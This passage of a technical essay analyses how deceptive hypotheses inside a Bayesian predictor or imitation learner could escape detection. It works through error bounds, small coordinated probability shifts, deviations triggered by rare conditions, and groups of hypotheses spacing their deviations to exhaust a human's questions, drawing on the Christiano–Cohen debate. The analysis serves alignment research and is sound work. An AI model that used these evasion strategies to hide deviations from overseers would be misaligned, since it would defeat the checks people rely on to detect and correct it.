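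When the true hypothesis gives only probabilities for outcomes, the error in each round is how much worse the mixture's forecast is than the true one, averaged under the true probabilities. Lattimore and colleagues give the standard result that the expected sum of these errors over all future rounds is at most the logarithm of 1/w, or about 20 bits here. The sum can exceed its expected value in an unlucky run, so they also prove a larger bound that holds with any chosen probability below 1. For 99% and a starting share of 2⁻²⁰, that bound is about 480 bits. Some increase over 20 bits is unavoidable. In their example, the truth is a fair coin and its only rival predicts heads every time. A long run of heads can give the rival most of the weight just before a tail rules it out, and with the same starting share there is at least a 1% chance that the errors add up to more than about 72 bits.

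### Deviations paid for by better prediction

The cap assumes that the deceptive hypothesis can't earn back what it loses. If the mixture contains only approximations to the truth, and the deceptive hypothesis approximates better than the honest ones, it gains weight between deviations. Let g be its average surplus over the best honest hypothesis, in bits per round. Its log odds against that hypothesis after t rounds are then roughly

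log prior ratio + g × t − total cost of its deviations.

The middle term grows without limit, and so does the number of deviations the hypothesis can make. With a surplus of 0.01 bits per round, the hypothesis gains 4 bits in 400 rounds, so it can make one 4-bit deviation every 400 rounds indefinitely without falling below its starting odds. In a million rounds that is 2,500 deviations, compared with six when the truth is in the mixture. In the earlier example, where the source produces 1s in even-length blocks, the surplus was about 0.082 bits per symbol, enough for a 4-bit deviation every 49 symbols.

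Sterkenburg's regret bound still holds here because its proof doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. On any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best honest hypothesis by at most a fixed number of bits. But a hypothesis that loses 4 bits in one round out of every 400 and gains them back over the other 399 has the same total loss as an honest one that is always slightly wrong. Because the bound limits only the total, the mixture can follow such a hypothesis indefinitely without exceeding it. The mixture is as good as any predictor in its pool in this sense of total loss, which is enough for someone who cares equally about every round but doesn't protect someone for whom one round in 400 matters more than the rest.

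Making the mixture larger can't guarantee in advance that it will contain a true hypothesis for all computable data. Sterkenburg adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that no computable learner can succeed on every computable sequence. For any computable learner, a second program can work out the learner's forecast in each round and then output the less likely of the two symbols, or either one if they are tied. The learner loses at least 1 bit in every round of that sequence, so its total loss grows without limit. If the learner is a mixture, the second program can't be one of its hypotheses, because the regret bound would then have capped the total loss. Every computable mixture therefore leaves out some computable hypothesis. The missing hypothesis need not be the one that generates the mixture's actual data, which will rarely come from a program built to defeat it.

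### The premises

The cap on deviations needs each of the following, roughly in the order in which the derivation uses them.

1. The mixture includes the true hypothesis with positive prior weight. Without it, a surplus like the one above can pay for deviations indefinitely.
2. The learner keeps every hypothesis and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If it drops the true hypothesis, there is nothing left to compare the deceptive one with. If it updates at half the usual rate, the 20-bit lead pays for eleven 4-bit deviations at even odds or better. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen noted that the logarithmic bound applies to a full mixture, and that a learner which follows only its most probable hypothesis has a much weaker one.
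3. After each forecast, the learner sees what happened and updates before it makes the next one. A false forecast that nobody checks costs nothing.
4. Each deviation costs at least c bits. The formula divides by c, so the cap rises as the deviations get smaller.
5. There is only one deceptive hypothesis. With more than one, the weight of one hypothesis no longer shows how much influence they have together.
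6. The control threshold is above zero and stays fixed. If later decisions are more sensitive to small probabilities, the hypothesis can recover influence without regaining any weight.
7. Hypotheses affect the world only through their forecasts. A program that found a way to alter its own weight in the computer's memory would not be subject to Bayes' rule at all.

The list doesn't include the rule for setting the prior weights, or any claim about why a deceptive hypothesis deviates or how clever its timing is. A hypothesis containing a brilliant agent would lose the same number of bits for the same false forecast as one that simply deviates at a preset time.

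### An early version of the argument

The central idea is older than the imitation-learning work by Cohen and his co-authors. It appears in a comment, apparently by Vanessa Kosoy, under Jessica Taylor's post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. Taylor imagines people who ask a predictor what a human in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Aliens elsewhere run the same kind of predictor on likely versions of its past data, followed by a message of their own, so that they control what it forecasts the human will write.

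The comment divides the problem into two tiers. In the first, the designers have to get the posterior probability of the correct hypothesis into "the same ballpark" as that of the malicious ones. The commenter suggests letting the learner refer to its own source code with little added complexity, which shortens the description of where the learner is in the world. In the terms used here, this would reduce the log prior ratio.

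In the second tier, both hypotheses have substantial weight, and the learner has to act sensibly despite the uncertainty. The commenter considers a learner that infers a teacher's goals from the teacher's behaviour. The correct and malicious hypotheses sometimes predict the same behaviour and sometimes diverge. They can't diverge all the time, because the malicious hypothesis loses weight whenever the learner observes the teacher at a point where the two disagree. This loss of weight is what caps the total, though the comment gives no formula or number. The commenter also anticipates that the malicious hypothesis could be designed to diverge only late, after any passive observation has ended.

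The commenter proposed that the learner give little importance to the times about which it is very uncertain and pursue only the goals it can infer from the rest. A reply compared this to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner may decline to make a forecast when it isn't confident. Lattimore and colleagues had already built such a learner from a Bayesian mixture in 2013. It uses the data to estimate an upper limit on its own error. Whenever that limit is too high, it declines to forecast and then sees the outcome. If it starts with K equally weighted hypotheses, the number of times it declines is at most a constant times (K/ε) × ln(K/δ), where ε is the error it tolerates and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

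A learner can avoid mistakes against one deceptive hypothesis by declining to predict whenever two plausible hypotheses disagree, and asking for the answer instead. Suppose it treats a hypothesis as plausible if it is no more than 20 bits behind the leader. In the running example, the truth starts 20 bits behind, just within this limit. Each question lowers the deceptive hypothesis's log odds against the truth by 4 bits. The log odds before successive questions are 20, 16, 12 and so on down to −20, so the learner asks eleven questions. It makes no mistakes because it never acts on the forecasts that lose the hypothesis its weight. But the learner needs to know in advance how far behind the truth might be. With a limit of 15 bits, it would have ignored the truth from the start and asked nothing.

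### What do the error bounds rule out?

In 2025, two commenters on Cole Wyeth's post about Christiano's argument disagreed about whether bounds of this kind offer any protection. The first defended replacing the Solomonoff prior with a computable prior that gives equal weight to all programs of a fixed length that run within a fixed time. Simple predictors still get more weight under this prior, because a predictor that needs only a few of a program's bits appears in many programs, one for each way of filling in the remaining bits. The commenter said that a learner using this prior has an excess loss over any efficient predictor of at most the length of that predictor's program in bits.

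The second commenter asked what would stop the programs in the mixture from having goals of their own, and the first pointed to the error bounds. The second replied that, as far as they knew, these were asymptotic or average-case results, which were useless here because a program with goals "can wait as long as it wants" before it makes a false prediction. They offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bounds could rule such programs out. The first answered that the bound covers the predictor's total expected error over all data points. The second already knew this and wasn't reassured, because a program that predicts well on average and chooses its errors carefully stays far below the bound.

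The first commenter was right about the form of the bound. It holds after every round and gives a number, whereas an asymptotic result would guarantee only that the errors eventually become rare, and would allow any finite number of them first. Delaying deviations doesn't increase the bound, because agreement with the truth leaves the 20-bit lead unchanged.

But the second commenter was right that the bound doesn't exclude deceptive hypotheses. A hypothesis that deviates six times and loses 4 bits each time loses 24 bits in total. Over a million rounds, that is 0.000024 bits per round, too little to notice in an average. The bound limits how many false forecasts get through, but not which ones. In the earlier example with 100 important rounds out of 100,000, a deceptive hypothesis that could deviate freely would spoil all 100. With a 20-bit lead, it can spoil six or seven using 4-bit deviations.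 To spoil all 100 with at least even odds each time, it would need a lead of 396 bits. Whether six is acceptable depends on what happens in those rounds.

Wyeth's post contains a related argument about timing. He considers the hypothesis that the learner is in a simulation whose operators might step in after any pivotal moment, and he assumes that such moments have short descriptions. Because the number of short descriptions is limited, pivotal moments must eventually become rare. Each one that passes without an intervention also counts against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis gives an intervention a probability of 1/2 each time, it loses 1 bit at every uneventful pivotal moment, and a 20-bit lead is gone after 20 of them, though those 20 could include most of the ones that matter. Wyeth accepts that this could take many years, during which fear of an intervention might still affect the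 learner's decisions at important moments.

The two commenters also disagreed about what the substitute prior would contain. The second noted that a limit on running time will usually exclude an exact simulation of our universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The first accepted this because most science outside particle physics also uses efficient approximations, and wanted only a computable predictor that works well. But without an exact hypothesis, the first premise of the cap fails. The learner's total loss will still be close to the best efficient predictor's, as the first commenter said. But if that predictor is a program with goals of its own, it can gain a surplus over the honest programs and keep deviating.

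## Small deviations in noisy data

The cap on the number of deviations is the deceptive hypothesis's lead divided by c, the fewest bits it can lose on any deviation. If the true hypothesis is certain of every outcome, a forecast false enough to make the wrong outcome look likelier loses more than 1 bit, so the cap is low. If outcomes are partly random, a deceptive hypothesis can also move a probability from 50% to 51%, which loses almost nothing on average. The 20-bit lead that allows six confident false forecasts allows about 69,300 of these small ones. The number of deviations is then a poor measure of a deceptive hypothesis's influence, so the calculation must also include the size of each one.

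### The average cost of a false probability

On the day of the reservoir decision, the true hypothesis gave rain a probability of 0.8 and the deceptive one gave it 0.1. The deceptive hypothesis loses 3 bits if it rains and gains about 2.17 bits if it stays dry, so its average loss is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2.17, or about 1.97 bits. Statisticians call this average the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of outcome x and q(x) is the deceptive hypothesis's probability for it, the divergence is

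D = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) ÷ q(x)).

It is zero if the two forecasts are identical and positive otherwise. A deviation may raise the hypothesis's weight on a given day by chance, but it always lowers that weight on average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats, so the 20-bit lead is 13.86 nats.

Now suppose the outcome is the toss of a fair coin and the deceptive hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.5 + e. Its average cost is

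D = −½ × ln(1 − 4e²) ≈ 2e² nats.

The average loss is small because the gains and losses nearly cancel. With e = 0.01, the hypothesis gains 0.0198 nats on heads and loses 0.0202 on tails, for an average loss of 0.0002. Halving a small shift divides the average loss by four, so the same lead lasts four times as long and the total shift doubles. The table shows how long a 20-bit lead lasts on average before the odds are even.

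| Shift in each round | Average cost (nats) | Rounds | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 27 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.087 | 159 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 679 | 68 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 69,300 | 693 |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 6.9 million | 6,930 |

### Limits on the total shift

With two possible outcomes, a hypothesis that shifts its probability by e from the true one loses at least 2e² nats on average, whatever the true probability is, so the squares of the shifts have a finite sum. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the corresponding result for the whole mixture: the squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones, summed over all outcomes and rounds, have an expected total of at most ln(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's weight at the start. In the running example after 60 observations, this limits the expected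 sum of e² to about 6.93. The mixture is therefore expected to be off by more than 0.1 in at most 693 rounds, and by more than 0.01 in at most 69,300.

The plain sum of the shifts has no such fixed limit. For a given sum of squares over T rounds, it is largest when all the shifts are equal, which gives

total shift ≤ √(T × lead in nats ÷ 2).

With a 20-bit lead and a million rounds, the hypothesis can shift each forecast by about 0.0026, for a total of about 2,630. Four million rounds would allow twice that total. The standard deviation of the number of heads in T fair tosses is ½√T, which grows at the same rate, so the total shift can reach about 5.3 standard deviations however long the learner runs. A bias can therefore stay hidden if it grows as fast as the ordinary noise, but not if it grows much faster.

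In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen remarked that a sequence of probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum. This can't happen if each probability is 0 or 1, because such a sequence tends to zero only if it is 0 from some point on. He was therefore wary of assuming that results for deterministic demonstrators extend easily to random ones. For example, a deceptive hypothesis could shift the probability it gives to heads on a fair coin by 0.4/n in round n. On average, it would lose only about 1 bit of posterior weight relative to the true hypothesis over all these shifts, but their sum is 5.8 after a million rounds and grows without limit.

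These losses are averages, and a hypothesis can last longer by chance. Lattimore and colleagues limit this effect using the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p(x) − √q(x))², which is about e² when a fair coin's probability is shifted by a small amount e. They prove that the expected sum of these distances, until the hypothesis's odds have fallen by a given factor, is at most the natural logarithm of that factor. The inequality behind their proof also limits the chance of a long run. For example, a hypothesis that shifts by 0.01 in every round has at most a 1% chance of keeping better than even odds for more than about 231,000 rounds, compared with an average of 69,300.

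### When small shifts do harm

Suppose a purchasing clerk chooses at random between two equally good suppliers, and a learner imitates her by sampling each order from the mixture's probabilities. For each order, the clerk records the choice she would have made, so the learner can check every forecast. A deceptive hypothesis assigns one supplier a probability of 51%. By the time the hypothesis has lost its lead, that supplier has received roughly 690 extra orders, although the clerk might have placed any one of them herself.

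Cohen described this strategy in the same comments. Even if the learner is bound to ask for help whenever a hypothesis makes a drastic false prediction, a deceptive hypothesis can lower the probability of one action the demonstrator might take and raise the probability of another that the hypothesis slightly prefers.

The harm depends on the shifts all going the same way. If a hypothesis shifted the forecast by 0.01 in a random direction each time, it would lose weight just as fast, but the errors would mostly cancel and typically leave a difference of about three orders. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when a harm requires many coordinated deviations from the Bayesian posterior, those deviations are unlikely to arise by accident if training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. But that argument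 covers only deviations from the posterior. If a deceptive hypothesis has most of the posterior weight, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will reproduce its coordinated shifts.

Small shifts in a forecast usually don't affect a decision that changes only at a threshold. If the town releases water whenever rain is more likely than not, and the true chance of rain is 90%, moving the forecast to 89% or even 60% doesn't change the decision. To change it, the hypothesis must bring the forecast down to about 50%, which uses up 0.37 nats of its lead, so a 20-bit lead is enough to do this about 37 times. If the true chance is 50.5%, a shift of one percentage point is enough, and the hypothesis can change the decision tens of thousands of times. But each changed decision is then only one percentage point more likely to be wrong.

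More generally, a small shift can change only those choices that are nearly tied by the learner's own measure of loss. Hutter proves that the mixture's expected number of errors exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most the order of the square root of the true hypothesis's expected errors, and that this bound can't be improved in general. If the true hypothesis makes no errors, the excess has a fixed limit, as it did for large deviations. Hutter also shows, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, that for any bounded loss the ratio of the mixture's total loss to the true hypothesis's tends to 1 as the true hypothesis's total loss grows without limit. This is reassuring if the loss function includes everything that matters, but it doesn't cover harm that the loss function omits, such as when two suppliers are nearly tied and one of them will use the money to do harm.

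A small shift can also be serious when the threshold is low. Take the learner that cancels a launch if it estimates at least a 1% risk of an explosion, and suppose the true risk is 1.5% while the deceptive hypothesis assigns 0.75%. The hypothesis loses 1 bit at each explosion but gains a little at every safe launch, because it assigned safety a higher probability. On average, it loses about 0.003 nats per launch. It needs two-thirds of the weight to keep the mixture's estimate below 1%, so it can lose 19 of its 20 bits. On average, the learner would approve about 4,500 launches that it should have cancelled, and about 68 of them would explode.

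### Imitating a random demonstrator

Kosoy's sketch, to which Cohen was replying, assumed that the demonstrator and all the hypotheses were deterministic. Her learner takes an action if every surviving hypothesis predicts it, or if the hypotheses that predict it outweigh those that predict the alternative by more than the deceptive ones could account for. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator. At first, each answer eliminates about half the remaining weight, and later at least one hypothesis. The number of questions is therefore roughly a logarithmic term plus the ratio of the deceptive hypotheses' total prior weight to that of the true one.

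Christiano agreed that this settled the deterministic case. When the human's behaviour is random, deception can consist of small shifts in probability, and he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio. At odds of a million to one, that would mean roughly a trillion questions instead of a million. He gave no derivation, but quadratic growth is plausible because it takes on the order of 1/e² observations to distinguish a shift of e from chance.

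Cohen and colleagues proved a bound for random demonstrators, where a single observation may not eliminate any hypothesis. Their learner's probability of taking each action is the lowest that any leading hypothesis gives it, and the learner uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator. In the example of the two suppliers, the true hypothesis gives each supplier 50%, while the deceptive one gives 51% and 49%. The learner chooses the favoured supplier 50% of the time and the other 49% of the time, and asks the clerk the remaining 1% of the time. The clerk chooses evenly, so the favoured supplier gets 50.5% of the orders, which is half the shift that the deceptive hypothesis predicts.

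But this learner sees the clerk's choice only when it asks. If a hypothesis disagrees by e, the learner asks with probability e, and the hypothesis loses about 2e² nats when it asks, so the average loss per round is about 2e³ nats. Shifts of 0.01 could therefore continue for 6.9 million orders instead of 69,300. This is why the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and allows infinitely many questions as long as they become rarer. Cohen and colleagues also bound the divergence between what happens under the imitator and under the demonstrator over t rounds. That bound grows as t to the power 2/3, the same rate at which the sum of the uncubed probabilities can grow when the sum of their cubes is finite.

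In the paper's example, the learner imitates a travel agent whose clients want restaurants with certain features. Each client wants each feature one third of the time, two thirds of the time or always. A client leaves once the recommendations are over 100 times more probable under some other set of rates than under the client's own. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times per run and no client left. Any two hypotheses differ by at least a third on some feature, so the simulation doesn't test shifts of one or two percentage points.

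A deceptive hypothesis loses the least posterior weight from a small shift in its predictions when the demonstrator is most random. If she takes an action with probability p, shifting that probability by a small amount e in one round lowers the hypothesis's log weight by about e² ÷ (2p(1 − p)) nats on average. Over a million rounds, the 20-bit lead allows a total shift of about 2,630 if p is 50%, but only about 520 if p is 99%. Research on imitation from a fixed set of demonstrations has found a similar difference. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses behaviour cloning with log loss, which picks the policy that gives the highest probability to the expert's recorded actions. If the expert never acts at random, the bound on the reward the imitator loses halves when the number of demonstrations doubles. If the expert does act at random, the bound falls more slowly because it contains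 a square root. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a tighter version depends on a variance term, which can be much smaller when the expert is nearly deterministic.

### Hypotheses that deviate at random

A deceptive hypothesis can also predict deviations at random times. Suppose the true hypothesis gives each true outcome probability 1, and the deceptive one always gives a false outcome probability h. Each time the true outcome occurs, the deceptive hypothesis loses log(1/(1 − h)) in log weight relative to the true one, because it gave that outcome only 1 − h. It therefore loses weight even though no deviation occurs. A 20-bit lead is gone after about 1,380 rounds if h is 1%, and after about 13,900 if h is 0.1%. The intervention hypothesis in Wyeth's example loses weight in the same way.

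When the true outcome is certain, a hypothesis that gives a false action a small probability h loses about h nats, so halving h only halves the loss. A 1% probability loses about 50 times as much as shifting a fair coin by one percentage point. The probabilities of false actions can therefore add up to at most 13.86 before a 20-bit lead (13.86 nats) is gone. A learner that samples its actions from the mixture would take fewer than 14 false actions on average, however the hypothesis distributes these probabilities.

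The hypothesis could deviate only in the 100 important rounds of the earlier example. A 20-bit lead would be enough for it to give the deviation a probability of almost 13% in each. A learner that samples its actions would then spoil about 12 of these rounds, while one that always acts on the likelier outcome would spoil none.

A hypothesis can assign some chance to a deviation in every round, forever, without losing all its weight, if those chances shrink fast enough. With chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it loses exactly 1 bit over infinitely many rounds without a deviation. But these chances add up to only about 0.64, whereas the shrinking shifts in the fair coin's probability had an unlimited total for about the same loss.

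Christiano expected any competent deceptive hypothesis to err with a probability below 1 divided by the feasible training time, and probably much less. It would then lose at most about 1.4 bits over all of training, so rounds without an error would hardly reduce its lead. Kosoy suggested running a system in n synthetic environments, each for as long as its eventual deployment, to reduce the probability of failure to the order of 1/n. She acknowledged that this would take prohibitive resources, though not exponentially many.

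Hubinger agreed that something like this might work against random deviations, but not against those triggered by a condition. His example was a system that deviates only after someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Testers who don't know the factors can't create that condition in a trial. Until it occurs, the hypothesis assigns no probability to a false outcome, so it loses no weight.

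## Several deceptive hypotheses at once

The cap on deviations assumes a single deceptive hypothesis, but a mixture large enough to contain one may contain many. A thousand of them could take turns deviating, each losing weight while the others keep theirs. Whether this lets them exceed the cap depends on how the learner uses the weights. If it averages the forecasts or takes a weighted majority, the group has the same effect as one hypothesis with the group's total weight, and the lead of a thousand equally weighted members is only ten bits larger than the lead of one. If the learner follows one hypothesis at a time, each member can cause a separate error, and if it asks a human whenever two hypotheses disagree, each member can cause a separate question.

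### Three schedules and four learners

Suppose a mixture gives equal prior weight to 1,024 hypotheses, of which one is true and 1,023 are deceptive. Each observation is a 0 or a 1, and every hypothesis predicts one of the two with certainty. Each deceptive hypothesis agrees with the true one in all rounds but one, when it predicts the wrong value and its weight falls to zero.

The 1,023 deceptive hypotheses could all deviate in the same round. Half of the hypotheses still in the mixture could instead deviate in each round, first 512, then 256, and so on down to 1, which takes ten rounds. The deceptive hypotheses could also deviate one at a time, which takes 1,023 rounds.

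Four learners can use the same posterior weights in different ways. A weighted-majority learner predicts whichever value has more weight behind it. In this setting it works like the Halving Algorithm, which *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) traces back to 1972. A sampling learner picks one hypothesis at random in each round, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and uses its prediction. A third always follows the most probable hypothesis. The fourth makes a prediction only if all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a human, who always gives the right answer.

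The table counts errors and questions, with every tie going against the learner.

| Learner | All together | Half each time | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority | 1 error | 10 errors | 1 error |
| Sampling from the posterior | about 1 error on average | 5 errors on average | 6.5 errors on average |
| Single most probable hypothesis | 1 error | up to 10 errors | up to 1,023 errors |
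| Consensus, otherwise ask | no errors, 1 question | no errors, 10 questions | no errors, 1,023 questions |

When all 1,023 deceptive hypotheses deviate together, they outweigh the truth in that round and then drop out. Under the halving schedule, there are ten rounds, each with a tie. The majority learner errs in all ten, while the sampling learner has an even chance of error in each.

When the hypotheses deviate one at a time, the majority learner makes one error, at the tie when only two hypotheses remain. Before that, the rest outweigh each deviator. The sampling learner errs with probability 1/1,024 in the first round, 1/1,023 in the next, and so on up to 1/2 in the last. These probabilities add up to 6.5.

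The learner that follows the most probable hypothesis makes 1,023 errors only in the worst case. The surviving hypotheses are all equally probable, and the figure in the table is for a learner that always follows the one about to deviate. If it broke ties at random, it would make 6.5 errors on average, like the sampling learner. But slightly unequal prior weights can produce the worst case without ties. This happens if the true hypothesis has the least weight and the others deviate one per round, heaviest first, so that the learner is always following the next one to deviate.

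### Logarithmic and linear caps

The mixture's total log loss is 10 bits under all three schedules, because the combined weight of the surviving hypotheses falls from 1 to 1/1,024 in each case. If the hypotheses deviate together, the mixture loses all 10 bits in one round. Under the halving schedule, it loses 1 bit in each of ten rounds. If the hypotheses deviate one at a time, the loss rises from 0.0014 bits in the first round to 1 bit in the last.

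Each error by a majority learner adds at least 1 bit to the mixture's loss, so a total loss of ten bits allows at most ten errors, however the deviations are scheduled. Littlestone and Warmuth give this as the general limit for the Halving Algorithm, which makes at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses in the pool, provided one of them is always right.

In each round, the sampling learner's chance of error is the fraction of the surviving weight on hypotheses that predict wrongly in that round. As with a hypothesis that deviates at random, these chances add up to at most the total loss in nats, here 6.93. Their sum comes closest to this limit when each chance is small, so the most effective schedule against this learner is for the deceptive hypotheses to deviate one at a time.

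The behavior of both learners depends only on the weight behind each outcome, not on the number of hypotheses. The weighted average of the group's forecasts also gives a probability to each outcome, so the group is equivalent to one hypothesis with the group's total weight. Under the halving schedule, that combined hypothesis gives the false value a probability of just over one half in the first round, two thirds in the ninth and 1 in the tenth. In the running example, a single hypothesis with a 20-bit lead could make six 4-bit deviations at even odds or better. If 1,023 hypotheses each had that lead and always deviated together, their combined lead would be 30 bits, and they could make eight such deviations.

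The learner that follows the most probable hypothesis gives it complete control, even if it has only 1/1,024 of the weight. Each error removes only that hypothesis, so the learner can make as many errors as there are other hypotheses that start with at least as much weight as the truth.

In *Consistency Theorems for Discrete Bayesian Learning*, Poland (2006) compares the guarantees when outcomes can be random. He measures each round's error by the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's forecast and the true one. If the truth has prior weight w, the mixture's expected total error is at most ln(1/w), while the bound for the most probable hypothesis is 21/w. If w is 1/1,024, the bounds are about 7 and 21,500. Poland finds the larger bound worrying, but notes that the actual error is smaller in many important cases.

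The dependence on 1/w is nevertheless real. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* studies the minimum description length principle, a closely related way of choosing one hypothesis, and includes an example showing that no general bound can do much better. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* contrasts two ways such errors can build up. In one example, the error stays at a significant level for about 1/w rounds. In the other, where every hypothesis describes a coin with a fixed bias, the error after n rounds is proportional to 1/n, and this continues for about 2 to the power of 1/w rounds. The total error is of the same order in both examples, but only the first pattern resembles a series of deceptive hypotheses that each make one serious error.

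Sampling from the posterior is also less safe when outcomes are random. Suppose a coin is fair, and the posterior is split evenly between a hypothesis that gives heads a 60% chance and one that gives it 40%. The mixture correctly forecasts 50%, but whichever hypothesis the learner samples is off by ten percentage points. Poland's bound for sampling therefore has an extra factor, the entropy potential, which measures how widely the posterior could spread if other hypotheses lost weight and the truth didn't. This factor is 6.93 with 1,024 equal priors, but it can grow in proportion to 1/w for priors that spread a lot of weight over very many hypotheses.

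The consensus learner asks a question whenever even one hypothesis predicts differently from the rest, so the cap on its questions grows linearly with the number of hypotheses. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, prove that this learner never errs and asks at most one question fewer than the number of hypotheses. Their example, which involves no deception, is a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron is there to keep the peace. With 32 patrons there are 992 possible pairs, so an owner who refuses to guess will say "I don't know" at most 991 times. The true maximum is lower, because the first answer rules out at least 31 pairs. A majority learner would make at most nine mistakes.

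Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, show that the linear cap is exact if, however many hypotheses remain, some input always separates one of them from all the rest. They also show how much permitting a few errors can reduce the number of questions. With 1,024 hypotheses and one permitted error, a learner can ask whenever at least 32 hypotheses are in the minority, and otherwise go with the majority. After its first error, fewer than 32 hypotheses remain, and it switches to consensus. It never asks more than 64 questions. On each of the three schedules in the table, it makes one error. It asks nine questions under the halving schedule, and none when the hypotheses deviate together or one at a time.

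Extra honest hypotheses help a pooled learner much more than a consensus learner. If 16 of the 1,024 hypotheses always predicted correctly, the majority learner could make at most six mistakes, because the surviving weight could never fall below 1/64. The consensus learner might still have to ask 1,008 questions, one for each deceptive hypothesis.

### Would the deviations come one at a time?

A linear cap is a practical problem only if the hypotheses that remain in the mixture spread their deviations across different decisions. In the 2021 debate under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case where a learner that must avoid every error would have to ask every time. The learner has N hypotheses about a human, one of them correct, and faces N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, the same catastrophic action is right according to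 every bad hypothesis and wrong only according to the correct one. On each of the others, the right action is catastrophic according to one bad hypothesis, a different one each time, and right according to all the rest.

On each decision, the learner therefore sees one hypothesis disagree with the rest, and the weights don't show whether that hypothesis is the correct one or a bad one. The learner has to ask on all N decisions, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1 divided by the correct hypothesis's prior weight. If it followed the majority, it would make an error on the one decision where the correct hypothesis disagrees with the rest, and that error would be the catastrophe. Accepting one error in exchange for far fewer questions, as Sayedi and colleagues do, doesn't help this learner.

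Cohen accepted the arithmetic but thought the case unrealistic. He had argued that ordinary wrong hypotheses would fail in large numbers early on, and he expected one question to remove many of the competent deceptive ones too, because a fair share of them should deviate at similar moments. Some moments are much better than others for a false prediction. Cohen also pointed out that hypotheses with different aims must make different false predictions, so those that deviate together would divide their weight among several false outcomes.

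In this debate, saying that a hypothesis "picks" a moment is shorthand for saying that the program contains a planner that picks it, such as the simulated beings in Xu's account. Christiano replied that a competent planner would avoid the crowded moments. If the chance of discovery is 99.99% at one moment and small at another, the planner should choose the second, even if less is at stake then.

Cohen treats deviating at different times as a public good among deceptive hypotheses. Each separate deviation uses up some of the human's willingness to answer questions, which helps every deceptive hypothesis that has not yet deviated. The one that deviates gains nothing, because the learner asks the human instead of acting on that hypothesis's forecast, and the answer then removes it. No deceptive hypothesis therefore has an incentive of its own to deviate at a different time from the others.

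Christiano thought this couldn't make successful deception very unlikely, since competent planners wouldn't adopt a strategy that was bound to fail. Cohen answered that competition can destroy everyone's gains, as when firms undercut each other until none makes a profit. Christiano objected that those firms have nowhere else to sell. If there were more countries than firms, the firms wouldn't all crowd into the same few, because they could do better in any country where a profit was still possible.

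He then argued more generally, supposing that the learner is willing to ask a billion questions and that there are a billion competent deceptive hypotheses whose gains are the learner's losses. The learner must then lose at least as much as it would at the billionth-best opportunity for deception. If it lost less, it would have failed to ask at one of the best billion opportunities, and some hypothesis would have made a mistake by not using that opportunity. Asking at random changes this bound only by a constant factor, because with two billion hypotheses and two billion opportunities, the learner asks at some of the opportunities with a probability of at most one half.

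Cohen answered that the learner doesn't have to decide in advance where to ask. The deceptive hypotheses commit to their predictions first, and the learner asks when the hypotheses it consults disagree. If the truth is among those hypotheses, every attempted deviation triggers a question. A deceptive hypothesis could then succeed only if others deviated first and the operators, after the billionth question, stopped consulting so many hypotheses. Cohen questioned whether any hypothesis would deviate first.

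Cohen is right if the human will answer every question, because then every opportunity to deviate is guarded. If the number of questions is limited, Christiano's concern applies again, although each deceptive hypothesis would still do better if the others went first. Cohen preferred to limit the share of rounds with a question rather than the total number of questions, so a delay between attempts would count as a partial success. A million questions would be a nuisance in the first two million rounds, but they would take up only 0.1% of a billion rounds.

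The public-good argument also applies only to hypotheses whose timing depends on a plan. A program that makes one false prediction at a preset time does so regardless of any benefit. It isn't deceptive by the definition used here, because the time wasn't chosen for its effect. But it still causes a question if its weight is high enough for the learner to consult it, and a set of such programs with different preset times would follow the one-at-a-time schedule without coordination.

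The argument doesn't apply to the learner that follows the most probable hypothesis. Only that hypothesis affects the learner's prediction, so a deceptive hypothesis can cause an error by waiting until it leads and then deviating. The next deceptive hypothesis to lead can do the same. A planner that can estimate its own rank therefore has a selfish reason to follow the worst schedule in the table, without sacrificing anything for the others.

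Christiano and Cohen also disagreed about how many deceptive hypotheses there would be. Cohen noted that one question is enough to stop a single hypothesis with n times the truth's weight, so the number of questions grows linearly with n only if many separate hypotheses each outweigh the truth. Christiano replied that one short deceptive program implies many longer ones. If a deceptive program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive programs no longer than the honest one, since 100 extra bits can take that many values. Cohen wasn't convinced that the bits could be added without overhead.

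In the running example, the deceptive hypothesis is 20 bits ahead of the truth. If 20 extra program bits could set the date of a deviation, there would be about a million variants with different dates, each with the same prior weight as the truth. Together they weigh as much as the original deceptive hypothesis, so adding them to a mixture increases the combined lead by only 1 bit, from 20 to 21. For a consensus learner, they could increase the number of questions from one to about a million. If the lead were Christiano's 100 bits, a consensus learner that asked a billion questions a second might need 40 trillion years to finish. The prior ratio is still disputed, so it is unclear whether such a lead exists.

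### Groups that wait

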